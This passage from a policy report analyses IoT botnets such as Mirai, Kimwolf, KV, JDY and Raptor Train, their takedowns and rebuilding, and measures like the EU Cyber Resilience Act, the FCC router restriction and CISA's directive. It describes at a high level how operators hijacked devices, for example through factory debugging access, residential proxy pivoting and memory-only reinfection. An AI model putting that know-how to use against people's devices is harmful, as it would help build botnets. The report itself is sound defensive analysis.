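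Faster home connections probably explain part of the increase. In 2016, Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam accounted for 41.5 percent of Mirai's infections. In one Aisuru attack in October 2025, 11 of the 20 networks that sent the most traffic were American internet providers. A country could therefore halve its number of weak routers and still see larger attacks if the rest had much faster connections.

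### Kimwolf and the cheap TV box

Kimwolf, an Android version of Aisuru, grew much larger by infecting a different kind of device, mostly cheap, unofficial TV streaming boxes. XLab's *Kimwolf Exposed* put it at 1.8 million infected Android devices in late 2025. Security Affairs' *Kimwolf botnet leverages residential proxies to hijack 2M+ Android devices* reports that another security company, Synthient, estimated more than 2 million.

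These boxes could be vulnerable within minutes of first being plugged in. Synthient's founder, Benjamin Brundage, bought several of the models most common in the botnet. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that virtually all of them came from the factory with a powerful debugging feature turned on. Developers use this feature to control an Android device from a computer, but it can give an attacker the same control.

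A home router normally blocks connections to that feature from the internet. Kimwolf's operators got around this by going through services that rent out household internet connections as proxies. This let them reach other devices on the same home networks, so they could add a box to the botnet even if it was never exposed to the internet.

On 19 March 2026, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany acted against Aisuru, Kimwolf and two smaller botnets, JackSkid and Mossad. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) put the four botnets' total at more than three million infected devices. Akamai, which helped with the operation, estimated that Aisuru and Kimwolf alone had infected one to four million, a range wide enough to suggest that nobody had an exact count.

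#### How many of the devices were old

No published count breaks these devices down by age or support status. The nearest substitute is to compare the two botnets. If Aisuru had 300,000 devices and Kimwolf had 1.8 million, about six in seven were in Kimwolf, which consisted mostly of cheap TV boxes that were already insecure when sold.

That share is uncertain because the two estimates come from different months. The Justice Department also describes most of the devices in the four botnets as internet-connected equipment "such as digital video recorders, web cameras, or WiFi routers", without mentioning TV boxes. Its list may only give examples, but it doesn't support the idea that TV boxes dominated. Not all of Aisuru's devices were old. Some of the flaws it exploited dated from 2022 or later, and some Totolink routers were infected because they were still receiving updates.

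Devices that were insecure from the start likely made up a large share of the biggest botnets in early 2026, and probably the majority. Old routers with known flaws were still worth recruiting, but a programme that removed only EoL equipment would have left most of Kimwolf in place.

### How the supply of weak devices refills

Taking down a botnet leaves its devices vulnerable, so other botnets can infect them. In August 2025, US authorities charged the alleged operator of Rapper Bot, a competitor of Aisuru, and seized its control servers. Dobbins told KrebsOnSecurity that the remaining botnets then divided up Rapper Bot's devices, and that Aisuru moved quickly to take a share.

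The larger operation in March 2026 faced the same difficulty. The next day, FastNetMon's *Aisuru and KimWolf disrupted, but the botnet cycle continues* (2026) reported that a new botnet was already appearing. FastNetMon sells protection against flooding attacks, so it has an interest in stressing that they will continue, but later figures don't show a lasting drop. The Hacker News' *Cloudflare Reports 18.2 Million Network-Layer DDoS Attacks in Q3, Up 38%* (2026) describes a rise after the takedown. Some of that rise may be unrelated to hijacked home devices, because attacks that bounce traffic off other people's servers grew by 215 percent.

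New devices can also come with a backdoor already installed. In November 2026, Google disrupted XCPE, a botnet of 1.3 million Android devices. *Google Dismantles XCPE Botnet of 1.3 Million Android Devices* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the Chinese manufacturer Videostrong created the botnet and ran it for profit. *Google Disrupts 1.3 Million-Device Android Botnet* (The Hacker News, 2026) links a backdoor in the devices' firmware to the company. A longer support period would not have helped the devices' owners, because the company responsible for the firmware was also the attacker.

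GreedyRat, another botnet of TV boxes, had more than 100,000 devices active each day, according to The Hacker News' *GreedyRat Botnet Turns Hijacked Android TV Boxes Into Cash* (2026). GreedyRat and XCPE are relevant here whether or not they descend from Mirai, because both draw on the same supply of insecure household devices as Mirai's descendants.

| Botnet | Date of estimate | Devices | Main types | How they became part of it |
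|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirai | September 2016 | 200,000 to 300,000 | Cameras, recorders, routers | Factory passwords |
| Aisuru | September 2025 | About 300,000 | Routers, cameras, recorders | Known flaws, zero-days and a compromised update server |
| Kimwolf | Late 2025 | 1.8 million | TV boxes | Debugging access left on at the factory |
| XCPE | November 2026 | 1.3 million | Android devices | Backdoor in the firmware |

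Modest annual sales can sustain such a population. In a steady market, the number of devices in use equals annual sales multiplied by average use time. If people keep a TV box for five years, sales of 360,000 insecure boxes a year would sustain a population of 1.8 million. The five-year figure is an assumption, since none of the surveys covered TV boxes.

Removing old devices without improving new ones would therefore bring only temporary relief. Suppose a government persuaded owners to unplug half of all insecure devices at once, while shops kept selling insecure ones at the same rate. If 14 percent of devices were retired each year, half of that improvement would be gone in about four and a half years. A ban on selling insecure devices would still leave the old ones in use.

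A botnet can also grow much faster than people buy new devices. Security Affairs reported that Kimwolf expanded rapidly over about two months, far too short a time for new sales to supply most of its two million boxes. Most were already in people's homes when the operators found a way to reach them. Any estimate of the vulnerable population that counts only devices attackers can reach today may therefore prove too low once someone finds another route into home networks.

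## State-linked botnets of old routers: KV, JDY and Raptor Train

Hackers need thousands of hijacked devices to flood a website but only a few to hide a spy's connection. Investigators have documented three networks that Chinese state-linked hackers built from other people's routers and cameras. The KV-botnet relayed traffic through about a hundred old devices at a time, JDY scans the internet with about 1,500, and Raptor Train had tens of thousands. The US government acted against KV in December 2023 and against Raptor Train in September 2024. The vulnerable devices stayed in place both times, so the aftermath is good evidence of how much a takedown can achieve without replacing them.

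### KV: a few old routers as a hiding place

Black Lotus Labs, the research team of the US network operator Lumen Technologies, first described the KV-botnet in December 2023. The team used traffic on Lumen's network to trace the botnet's activity back to at least February 2022. One of the botnet's users was Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group. Microsoft believes the group wants to be able to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis.

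The KV botnet had two main parts. The operators used one, JDY, to scan for targets and the other, also called KV, to reach the most valuable ones by hand. In the summer of 2022, the KV part consisted mainly of Cisco RV320 and DrayTek Vigor routers. By that November, most of its devices were NETGEAR ProSAFE firewalls, and a year later the operators began adding Axis network cameras. Most of the products in KV had reached end of life. Cisco, for example, had stopped maintaining the RV320's firmware in January 2021, about a year before the earliest known activity.

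These devices hid the hackers' locations. *Defending against China-nexus covert networks of compromised devices* (2026), an advisory from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and agencies in nine other countries, describes the usual route. The intruder connects to an entry point, passes through several hijacked devices and exits through one usually in the same region as the target, so the connection looks local.

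Black Lotus Labs saw part of such a chain in July 2022. For several days, a ProSAFE firewall exchanged a large amount of data with an address at an internet provider in Guam, a US territory in the Pacific. The same address was in contact with a DrayTek router, and DrayTek routers were passing data to one another.

KV usually had fewer than 100 infected devices in any given month, although the number passed 400 in November 2022. The server that delivered the malware typically accepted connections for only about an hour at a time, at irregular intervals, which suggests people chose and infected the devices by hand. A small network was harder to notice but still large enough for its purpose.

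### What the FBI could and couldn't fix

On 6 December 2023, a US judge signed the first warrant authorising the FBI to clean up infected routers in the United States. The FBI used the botnet's own control system to delete the malware, then blocked the routers from communicating with the devices that controlled the botnet. The Justice Department's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People's Republic of China used to conceal hacking*, published on 31 January 2024, put the number of infected US routers in the hundreds. The vast majority of the botnet's routers were Cisco and NETGEAR models that had reached end of life.

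Restarting a router would have cleared KV's malware, as it did Mirai, but it also removed the FBI's block and left the router open to reinfection. The block did not fix the underlying flaws, and the Justice Department warned that the cleaned routers were still vulnerable to Volt Typhoon and other hackers. The FBI notified the owners, in some cases through their internet providers, and urged them to replace any end-of-life router. The US government has not published how many owners did so.

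### The failed attempt to rebuild

The operators seem to have noticed the clean-up almost immediately. According to *KV-botnet*, a follow-up report from Black Lotus Labs in early 2024, they spent eight hours on 8 December, nearly ten hours the next day and one hour on 11 December trying to retake devices. Their server contacted 3,045 devices.

| Type of device | Number contacted |
|---|---|
| NETGEAR ProSAFE firewalls | 2,158 |
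| Cisco RV320 and RV325 routers | 310 |
| Axis cameras | 29 |
| DrayTek Vigor routers | 17 |
| Not identified | 531 |

The ProSAFE firewalls made up a third of the 6,613 that Censys could see worldwide. Contact with the server does not prove infection, and only 630 of the 3,045 devices communicated with it on more than one day. Black Lotus Labs treats this as a reinfection rate of 21 percent. The total of 3,045 is approximate, because the team's timeline lists about 3,246 addresses for 9 December alone.

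The attempt failed because Lumen blocked the operators' servers. It began discarding all traffic to the known servers on 12 December. It also blocked a backup server that had started communicating with infected devices on 5 December, a day before the warrant, and whose last known contact was on 3 January. The researchers found no new KV control servers during the rest of January and concluded that KV was inert.

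A shortage of vulnerable devices played no visible part in this. The operators had been able to contact a third of all visible ProSAFE firewalls in about 19 hours of work, and KV normally needed only about 100 devices. Ordinary replacement is almost no obstacle to a botnet this small, because even if owners retired 14 percent of the remaining firewalls each year, the total would take about 28 years to fall from 6,613 to 100.

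In November 2024, SecurityScorecard, a US company that rates firms' security, found a group of hijacked NETGEAR, Cisco and MikroTik devices routing traffic around the world. It called the group JDYFJ, a name taken from the security certificates on JDY's servers. SecurityWeek's *China's Volt Typhoon Rebuilding Botnet* presented the finding as the botnet's return. Black Lotus Labs wrote in June 2026 that KV had remained largely defunct while JDY stayed active, so SecurityScorecard had probably seen JDY, a surviving part of the old botnet, rather than a rebuilt KV.

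### JDY after the takedown

JDY's operators use it to find targets. Its devices contact other addresses on the internet, record which services respond and send the results to a central server. When someone publishes a new flaw in a product, the operators can quickly find organisations that use that product. Black Lotus Labs saw scans for equipment from Fortinet, a firewall maker, increase immediately after the disclosure of a new flaw. Most of the addresses that JDY scanned belonged to the US military and associated organisations. Defenders are less likely to recognise and block the scans because they come from many home and office addresses.

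Until early 2024, every known device in JDY was a Cisco RV320 or RV325. JDY shrank from about 1,500 devices in December 2023 to about 650 in mid-January 2024, even though the FBI seems to have aimed its operation at KV. The researchers think the operators neglected JDY while they tried to save KV. Lumen also blocked JDY's servers in December and again in January.

By June 2026, JDY had more than 1,500 devices again, most of them in the United States, which returned it to its December 2023 size. Uren (2026), in *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting*, notes that JDY has more than doubled since the KV takedown, which is true if measured from its low point in January 2024. The recovery took at most two and a half years, and possibly much less, since there are no published counts from the period in between.

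The mix of devices in JDY changed more than the number. The botnet now includes equipment from Cisco, Araknis, Mimosa Networks, Ubiquiti, DrayTek, Hikvision and Linksys. Replacing two Cisco models would have eliminated it in 2023, but would remove only some of its devices in 2026. Black Lotus Labs did not name the new models, so it is unclear how many still get security updates.

#### Did Volt Typhoon infect 30 percent of these Cisco routers?

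SecurityScorecard examined traffic records for 1,116 Cisco RV320/325 routers and found that 325 of them, or 29 percent, had communicated with two known control servers. The company concluded that these routers "may have been compromised", but the title of its report, *Volt Typhoon Compromises 30% of Cisco RV320/325 Devices in 37 Days* (2024), states the compromise as fact, and that claim has been widely repeated.

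SecurityScorecard's 37-day observation period ran from 1 December 2023 to 7 January 2024. JDY had been infecting these models since February 2022, and many of the 325 could have been infected long before the observation began. The figure therefore doesn't measure how quickly the botnet spread.

The 30 percent figure is also not a reliable estimate of the share of all RV320 and RV325 routers that were infected. Around the same time, Black Lotus Labs counted about 1,500 devices in JDY, all of them these two models. That is more than the 1,116 routers in SecurityScorecard's whole sample, though Black Lotus Labs may have counted some routers more than once because their addresses changed. With 1,500 infected routers, the share would be 30 percent only if 5,000 were in use, and higher if fewer were. In a post about the botnet's supposed return in November 2024, SecurityScorecard repeated the 30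 percent figure without its earlier caution.

According to SecurityScorecard's report, two of the flaws that Volt Typhoon could have used became public in January 2019, and Cisco maintained the firmware for another two years. If the attackers got in through those flaws, the routers became vulnerable while Cisco still supported them, and the end of support only meant that any remaining flaws would not be fixed. Black Lotus Labs did not find out how the attackers first got in, so this remains a possibility.

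### Raptor Train's three tiers

Raptor Train was built for volume. Black Lotus Labs' *Derailing the Raptor Train* (2024) traces it back to May 2020 and attributes it to Flax Typhoon, another Chinese state-linked group. It had three tiers:

- Tier 1 was the hijacked equipment: routers, cameras, video recorders and network storage devices.
- Tier 2 was a set of rented servers that broke into new devices, delivered the malware and passed on commands. The operators replaced each server after about 75 days on average.
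- Tier 3 was the management layer, where staff used a program called Sparrow to control the whole network. They connected to the Tier 2 servers by hand only during Chinese working hours, from Monday to Friday.

The malware on most Tier 1 devices was a modified version of Mirai. Like the original, it could flood websites with traffic, but Black Lotus Labs never saw the operators use it for that. The operators used the network to scan and possibly break into organisations, mainly in the United States and Taiwan, including military and government bodies, universities and telecommunications companies.

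The botnet grew slowly from 2020 to 2022, when the researchers saw only one to five control servers at a time. One part of it had several hundred devices between February and May 2023, then grew to at least 10,000 in June. Two further campaigns overlapped with it that summer, one targeting particular models of modem, camera, recorder and ASUS router. Together they brought the botnet to its peak of more than 60,000 active devices in June 2023.

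The botnet later shrank, with fewer than 10,000 devices active from January to March 2024. The operators then expanded it to about 30,000 devices in August 2024, with more than 60 control servers that summer. They also began to hijack new kinds of equipment, including storage devices from QNAP and Synology. The number of active devices seems to have depended on the operators' effort, since the supply of vulnerable devices can't have fallen by five sixths and then tripled within 14 months.

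### How many infections a day it took

In a sample of about 30,000 Tier 1 devices, the average device stayed in the botnet for 17.44 days. Like Mirai, most of the malware did not survive a restart. To stay the same size, the botnet had to replace every device it lost:

infections per day = active devices ÷ average stay in days

With devices staying infected for an average of 17.44 days, keeping 30,000 in the botnet in August 2024 required about 1,720 new infections a day (30,000 ÷ 17.44). At the peak of 60,000 devices, the same average would require about 3,440 a day.

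Two other figures in the report provide a rough check on the estimate of 3,440 a day. One server delivered more than 20,000 copies of the malware between December 2023 and January 2024. Over two full months, that is about 320 a day, enough to sustain about 5,600 devices, which is consistent with the researchers' count of fewer than 10,000 in early 2024. In mid-2023, more than 60,000 addresses contacted the first set of malware servers over two months, or about 1,000 a day. This is well below 3,440, but it covers only one of the campaigns then under way, and a device infected three times from the same address counts once. The daily estimate is therefore accurate to within a factor of two or three.

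Many of these infections must have been repeats. At 1,720 a day with no repeats, the operators would have infected 200,000 devices in less than four months, but Black Lotus Labs counted just over 200,000 in about 15 months.

#### Why the operators needed no lasting foothold

To survive a restart, malware has to store itself permanently on the device. Attackers have to work out how to do this for each type of device, and investigators can later find the stored file. Black Lotus Labs recovered only samples that ran in memory and deleted themselves from storage. The operators had attacks for more than 20 types of device and a large supply of vulnerable ones, so they could lose a device when it restarted and infect it again later.

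As a result, the operators barely notice when owners replace old devices. If owners retire 14 percent of devices a year, a botnet of 30,000 loses about 12 a day to retirement. It loses about 1,700 a day for other reasons, and the operators replace those too.

Even a large clean-up might not shrink such a botnet. Suppose the same 200,000 vulnerable devices supplied the 30,000 active ones, each infected 15 percent of the time on average. If half the vulnerable devices disappeared, the operators could still keep 30,000 active by having each remaining device infected 30 percent of the time. They would have to reinfect devices sooner after each restart, which takes more scanning but no new attack methods. The botnet would have to shrink only when the number of vulnerable devices approached the number the operators wanted active.

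### What 200,000, 260,000 and 1.2 million count

Published figures for Raptor Train's size range from 30,000 to 1.2 million. *People's Republic of China-Linked Actors Compromise Routers and IoT Devices* (2024), a joint advisory from the FBI, the National Security Agency and other partners, gives the largest figures. *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet Used by People's Republic of China*, the Justice Department's takedown announcement, gives another and was published the same day, 18 September 2024.

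| Figure | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| About 30,000 | Black Lotus Labs | Devices active at one time in August 2024 |
| Over 60,000 | Black Lotus Labs | Devices active at the peak in June 2023 |
| Over 200,000 | Black Lotus Labs | All devices that joined between mid-2023 and September 2024 |
| Over 200,000 | Justice Department | Devices in the botnet at the takedown |
| Over 260,000 | FBI | Devices in the botnet as of June 2024 |
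| Over 1.2 million | FBI | Records in the operators' database, past and active |

The 1.2 million figure is the number of entries in a database on the operators' management servers, including entries for devices they no longer controlled. The entries covered more than 385,000 different devices in the United States. If the US share of the database was 48 percent, as in the June 2024 count, the database held about 800,000 different devices, and about a third of its entries were repeats.

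The gap between 260,000 and 30,000 is harder to explain, because both figures are supposed to describe the botnet in the same summer. The FBI may have counted every device that had been in contact over a longer period. At 1,720 infections a day, a botnet that started with 30,000 devices would have included 260,000 different devices after about four and a half months, or longer if some were infected more than once.

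The two counts may also cover different equipment. Black Lotus Labs lists Taiwan and Brazil among the places with the most infected devices. The FBI's table of the 19 leading countries doesn't include Taiwan, and it lists only 800 devices in all of South America. It also labels 89 percent of the devices as x86, the processor type found in most PCs and servers, while home routers and cameras mostly use other types. Either the 260,000 included a lot of equipment other than home routers and cameras, or the operators' database recorded the processor type incorrectly. The 30,000 figure is the better measure of how many devices an operator can use on a given day.

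### Was end of life the main cause?

The FBI and its partners wrote that many of the devices in Raptor Train were "likely still supported by their respective vendors". In KV, by contrast, nearly all the routers had reached end of life. Since Raptor Train was hundreds of times larger than KV, it is hard to argue that unsupported equipment is the main reason states can build such botnets.

The statement is a judgement, and the agencies gave no percentage. They seem to have relied at least partly on the version of Linux that each device was running. By that measure, some devices had lost support as early as 2016 and others were still supported. But a device's Linux version is a poor guide to whether its maker still issues updates, because makers often build new firmware on outdated versions, as Fraunhofer's 2022 audit showed. This test can therefore misclassify supported routers as unsupported,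 which would make the true supported share higher. The uncertainty about what the 260,000 devices were applies here too.

The flaws the operators used support the agencies' view. They date from 2015 to July 2024, according to TechRepublic's *China-Linked Attack Hits 260,000 Devices, FBI Confirms*. The FBI notes that one affected router, the DrayTek Vigor2960, is no longer supported by its maker. For MikroTik routers and a modem from the Australian provider Telstra, the FBI gives the first firmware release that isn't affected, so an update would have fixed the flaw. The share of hijacked devices that were still supported can't be worked out from the FBI's list, because it also includes flaws in office software that the operators used against other targets. Black Lotus Labs says the operators probably also used zero-days.

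KV, and JDY in its early years, relied mainly on devices that had reached end of life, but for Raptor Train this was probably only one of several conditions. An operator who needs a hundred devices can choose old firewalls that nobody will ever fix, but reaching tens of thousands means taking whatever is vulnerable, and much of that is supported equipment whose owners haven't installed an update. Removing every unsupported device would therefore have hurt KV far more than Raptor Train.

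### The Raptor Train takedown

In September 2024, the FBI took control of the operators' servers and used them to send commands that disabled the malware on infected devices. Someone flooded the FBI's servers with traffic during the operation but failed to stop it. The Record's *FBI says it recently dismantled a second major China-linked botnet* (2024) reports that Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, said the operators tried to move the botnet to new servers and then abandoned it.

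As with KV, the devices stayed vulnerable, and the organisation behind Raptor Train survived. The Justice Department identified it as Integrity Technology Group, a publicly traded company in Beijing, which let its customers log in to an online application to control hijacked devices. Starks (2026), in *DOJ, FBI seize Flax Typhoon-linked hacking tools Microscan, FishHub*, reported in October 2026 that US authorities had seized two more hacking tools that the company allegedly operated, so it was apparently still supplying hackers two years after losing Raptor Train.

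### Comparing the three

| | KV | JDY | Raptor Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main use | Relaying traffic to and from chosen targets | Scanning for targets | Scanning and break-ins on a large scale |
| Devices active at one time | Usually under 100 | About 650 to 1,500 | Under 10,000 to over 60,000 |
| Dependence on unsupported models | Very high | Total at first, unknown since it spread to more makers | Partial |
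| After the takedown | Rebuild failed, largely defunct in 2026 | Halved, then back to its old size by June 2026 | Abandoned, but its operator continued with other tools |

KV, the botnet that depended most on old equipment, did not recover, while JDY recovered partly by moving to new kinds of device. The timing of KV's attempt to rebuild suggests that it failed because its operators lacked a control server that Lumen hadn't blocked, rather than because it depended on old models. They could still reach thousands of suitable firewalls. After public exposure, they may also have judged that a new network was safer than the old one.

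These botnets take longer to detect than to rebuild. KV had been active for nearly two years when the FBI acted, and Raptor Train for more than four. A takedown can still deprive a hacking group of its network for months, which is useful in a crisis.

### The picture in 2026

The NCSC believes that most Chinese state-linked hacking groups now use covert networks of this kind, that several groups may share one network, and that Chinese security companies create and maintain them. Most of the hijacked devices are home and small-office routers. The operators add new devices as owners patch or remove hijacked ones, so lists of known bad addresses go out of date quickly.

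In August 2026, the United States acted against another of these suppliers. The FBI's *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes a group that belongs to a company in Nanjing and has been active since 2018. Its QScan product searches for vulnerable devices and organisations, and its QTRouter relay network hides where customers connect from. The group has also built at least three systems for managing hijacked smart devices. Uren expects the same cycle of discovery, disruption and rebuilding to continue.

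QTRouter sends traffic through hijacked devices, servers at the cloud provider Alibaba, and Fastlink, a commercial service that relays customers' connections. Lumen's researchers think the group pays for Fastlink because that is easier than hijacking and managing more devices. If weak routers became scarce, such a group could rent more of its connections, but rented addresses would not blend in with household traffic as well as a router in the target's region does.

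## What hardening incentives change, and when each begins to work

Lasting protection against botnets depends on changing the devices themselves. An incentive can improve devices that makers haven't sold yet, keep updates coming for devices in use, or get old devices unplugged. The table gives lead times from the first formal proposal or, where there was no public proposal, from the day an agency issued the order.

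| Measure | What it changes | Who must act | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Length of support for new products | Manufacturers | About five years, from September 2022 to December 2027 |
| UK product security law | Factory passwords and published support periods of new products | Manufacturers and sellers | About two and a half years, from November 2021 to April 2024 |
| US restriction on foreign-made routers | Which new models can go on sale | Manufacturers | Three days in March 2026 |
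| US directive BOD 26-02 | Unsupported equipment in federal agencies | The agencies | None for updates, 12 to 18 months for removal |
| Consumer Reports' model law | End-of-support notices and equipment from internet providers | Manufacturers and providers | Unknown, because a legislature would have to adopt it |
| Buterin's owner liability | Any equipment that an AI could take over | Owners and operators | Unknown, because a legislature would have to write and pass it |

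The two quick measures relied on powers US agencies already had, while the slow ones needed new legislation and then time for manufacturers to prepare.

### Longer support for new products

The Cyber Resilience Act is the first law Kustosch and colleagues know of that sets how long makers of a broad range of products must provide security updates. The EU adopted it at the end of 2024, and its main requirements apply from December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to fix vulnerabilities for as long as people can be expected to use the product, with a minimum of five years unless the expected use is shorter.

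Each manufacturer sets its own support period, but it must consider what users can reasonably expect, the nature of the product and any other EU law on the product's lifetime. It may also consider how long similar products get support and how long suppliers support the main components. These optional factors could keep periods close to five years, because competitors' support is often short and chip companies generally stop issuing updates after two or three years. Users' expectations favor longer periods, because Europeans predict that a router will last about seven years and most participants in the survey expected updates for a device's full lifetime.

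National authorities will check the manufacturer's reasoning, and they can take a product off the EU market if they find its support period too short. How much the law achieves beyond five years depends on how strict they are. An older EU law, the Sale of Goods Directive, already requires updates for as long as a consumer may reasonably expect, yet the two Dutch retailers still most often listed 12 or 24 months for cameras. Unlike that directive, the new law requires manufacturers to document how they arrived at a support period, which gives authorities a record to check.

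Britain's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act requires manufacturers to publish a minimum support period but lets them choose its length. It also bans factory passwords that every unit of a model shares, the weakness that Mirai used. The password ban protects a new device from the day its owner switches it on. A longer support period helps only after the shorter one would have ended. If the maker of a camera sold in January 2028 would otherwise have promised two years of updates, the EU law's longer support period first helps that camera's owner in 2030.

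Neither law requires anyone to unplug an old device. Both place their duties on the businesses that make or sell products, so a household can legally keep using a router from 2015. Even if an EU authority recalled a model, the recall would depend on owners sending their devices back. The EU law could help people in other countries, but only those who own newer models, since makers sell the same models worldwide and may release the same updates everywhere.

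### The US restriction on new router models

A rule on new products can slow replacement if it makes those products scarcer or more expensive. Critics expect this effect from the FCC's decision of 23 March 2026 to stop authorising new foreign-made consumer routers. FCC (2026) counts design and development as production, along with manufacturing and assembly, so the restriction covers both a router designed in California and assembled in Vietnam and one designed in Taiwan and assembled in Texas.

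The FCC could act quickly because US law requires it to list any equipment that national security agencies find to be an unacceptable risk. It received the agencies' finding on 20 March and listed the routers three days later.

The restriction applies only to new models. An FCC press release confirms that people can keep using their current routers and that shops can keep importing and selling models the FCC has already approved. But Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026), a law firm's summary of the rules, says that even a new variant of an approved model needs a new authorisation.

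#### The security case and the objections

The agencies justified the restriction by saying that dependence on foreign routers creates a weak point in the supply chain that could disrupt the US economy and national defence, and that attackers could use the routers to damage critical infrastructure and harm people directly. They cited hacking campaigns by Volt Typhoon and Flax Typhoon, the groups behind KV and Raptor Train, and by Salt Typhoon, another Chinese group. They also warned that foreign-made routers could contain built-in backdoors.

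*Fake cybersecurity* (2026), a critique from the Internet Governance Project, a US research group, argues that the restriction targets the wrong devices. Volt Typhoon and Flax Typhoon exploited unpatched flaws, weak passwords and exposed settings pages, and nobody has identified a backdoor built into the hardware in either campaign. The old Cisco and NETGEAR routers in the KV botnet had received FCC authorisation years earlier. If the newest foreign models can't be sold, households will either pay more for a modern router or, more likely, keep their old one longer.

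EFF, a US digital rights group, objects that the restriction doesn't distinguish between makers with good and bad security records. Foreign makers therefore gain nothing from a good record, and domestic makers face less competition even if their security is poor.

The Internet Governance Project gets parts of the rule wrong. For example, it describes a ban on routers from countries such as China and Russia, but the FCC's list includes routers from every foreign country. Its argument about replacement doesn't depend on that error. The agencies' concern about backdoors has some basis, since Google linked the XCPE botnet to a backdoor in a Chinese manufacturer's firmware. But the affected devices were Android devices, not routers, so this restriction would not have kept them out of the country.

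#### Changes since March 2026

Exemptions have made the restriction much milder. A manufacturer can apply to the Department of War or the Department of Homeland Security for conditional approval to introduce new models. According to *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Consumer-Grade Routers to Covered List* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley, these approvals last up to 18 months, and applicants must submit plans for moving production to the United States.

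Netgear and Eero have approvals until October 2027 (Consumer Reports, 2026). ASUS received one in September that runs until 6 March 2028, but TP-Link still had none at that point (Oberoi, 2026, *Another big name gets the green light to keep selling foreign-made routers*). Telecompaper's *FCC awards conditional exemptions to Zyxel and EnGenius consumer routers* describes further approvals in November for specific products.

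Internet providers supply many replacement routers. In October, the FCC also gave members of two of their industry associations, NCTA and ACA Connect, a one-year waiver to modify foreign-made routers, according to Telecompaper's *FCC issues Covered List waiver for ISP-modified internet routers*.

The restriction has probably delayed few replacements so far, because existing models are still on sale and several large makers have been approved. The risk would grow if approvals lapsed and shops had to keep selling ageing models. A router released in January 2025 with four years of support would have three years of updates left if bought in January 2026, but only one if bought in January 2028. Even if people replaced their routers as often as before, the new ones would lose support sooner after purchase.

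### Updates for routers already in use

The FCC's restriction would also have barred security updates for approved routers, under rules the FCC had adopted five months earlier. The agency waived that bar, originally until 1 March 2027.

CE Pro's *FCC Extends Software Update Cutoff on Foreign-Made Routers Until 2029* (2026) reports that industry groups warned any flaw found after that date would stay open to attack. When the FCC extended the waiver to January 2029, it also expanded the waiver to include more substantial software changes, for which manufacturers must submit test results. FCC staff plan to recommend that the agency consider making the waiver permanent.

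A temporary waiver is shorter than the life of a router. A router bought in March 2026 and kept for seven years would be in use until March 2033. If the waiver ended in January 2029, the maker could not lawfully update that router for its last four years. Manufacturers may also hesitate to plan longer support while its legality is uncertain. Making the waiver permanent would remove that problem, but would only restore the situation before March 2026.

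### Ordering and paying for removal

CISA's Binding Operational Directive 26-02, issued on 5 February 2026, is the clearest example of a rule that applies directly to old equipment. The requirements below come from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA shifts federal cyber security landscape with sweeping mandate*, with dates counted from the day of issue.

| Deadline | What agencies must do |
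|---|---|
| Immediately | Update unsupported software to a supported version if the maker offers one |
| 5 May 2026 (3 months) | Report which devices on CISA's list of unsupported equipment they have |
| 5 February 2027 (12 months) | Remove listed devices that have lost support by that date, and extend the inventory to all devices that are unsupported or will be within a year |
| 5 August 2027 (18 months) | Remove all the unsupported edge devices they have identified |
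| 5 February 2028 (24 months) | Have a permanent process for finding such devices and removing them before support ends |

As of early December 2026, the first compulsory removals are two months away. Help Net Security notes that agencies may postpone even the immediate updates if these would disrupt a critical function. The final requirement could make the most lasting difference, because an agency that replaces each device before its EoL date will have no unsupported devices.

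CISA also urges organisations not bound by the directive to follow it. The directive exempts cloud services that agencies buy through a government-approved marketplace, as well as the systems that control physical equipment. Agencies have to pay for the replacements themselves.

In an emergency, CISA can order faster action. *ED 25-03*, its directive on certain Cisco firewalls, required agencies to find them all, check them for signs of a break-in and disconnect the unsupported ones. CISA has authority over these agencies, and they have IT staff to carry out its orders. A government that gave households the same order would have to find millions of routers whose owners often don't know the brand.

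Paying for replacements avoids some of that difficulty but can become expensive. Under a 2019 law, the US government pays smaller telecommunications companies to remove equipment from the Chinese makers Huawei and ZTE. The Internet Governance Project reports that the initial estimate was $1 billion and that Congress provided $1.9 billion, but companies asked for nearly $5 billion. Some began removing equipment before they had enough money to finish replacing it. Replacing ten million household routers at an assumed $100 each would cost $1 billion before delivery and customer support. A subsidy could start as soon as a government had the money, but it would still depend on owners coming forward.

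### What internet providers could do

Internet providers know their customers' addresses and often know which router each customer has. Consumer Reports' *The Connected Consumer Product End of Life Disclosure Law* (2025) presents a model law that uses this information. It would require providers to remove the equipment they supplied to customers' homes when it reaches its end of life.

The model law would also require manufacturers to guarantee a minimum support period that fits reasonable expectations, and to put its end date on the package or show it at the point of sale. When support was about to end, they would have to tell owners about the resulting security risks and how to keep using the product safely.

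The duty to collect equipment would probably work better than the notices. Few owners stop using a device when its updates end, so a warning alone would leave many routers in place. A provider that has to retrieve its own routers can send each customer a new one and disconnect the old one. But the duty would not cover routers that people bought in shops.

Providers can replace routers without a law, as Canadian providers did with Wi-Fi 7, but they have little financial reason to replace a router that still works. The provider pays for the new device and answers the support calls, while most of the benefit goes to strangers whom a botnet would otherwise have attacked. A legal duty, or liability for the damage, would give the provider a reason to prevent those attacks.

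Blocking traffic is faster than replacing equipment. A provider can block incoming connections to services that botnets attack, or cut off a botnet's control servers, as Lumen did with the KV botnet. The provider has to update the blocks as the botnet's operators change servers or find another way in.

A provider could also limit a customer's connection until the customer deals with an infected router. Unlike the other blocks, this gives the owner an immediate reason to act. It also risks cutting off people who need the internet for work or to call for help, so a provider would need support staff and perhaps spare routers to send out. This approach would miss vulnerable devices that are not yet infected, and infected ones that relay too little traffic to attract attention.

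### Buterin's proposal for owner liability

Buterin raised liability for equipment owners in *d/acc* after considering who else could pay for harm that an AI causes. His first choice is the AI's user, who decides what to do with it. One objection is that some users are anonymous or have little money, so nobody could pay for a catastrophe. Buterin thinks people can overstate this problem, because the average customer of an AI company is large enough to be held liable. But he accepts that somebody with resources, perhaps the company that developed the AI or the one that offers it as a service, needs a reason to take care.

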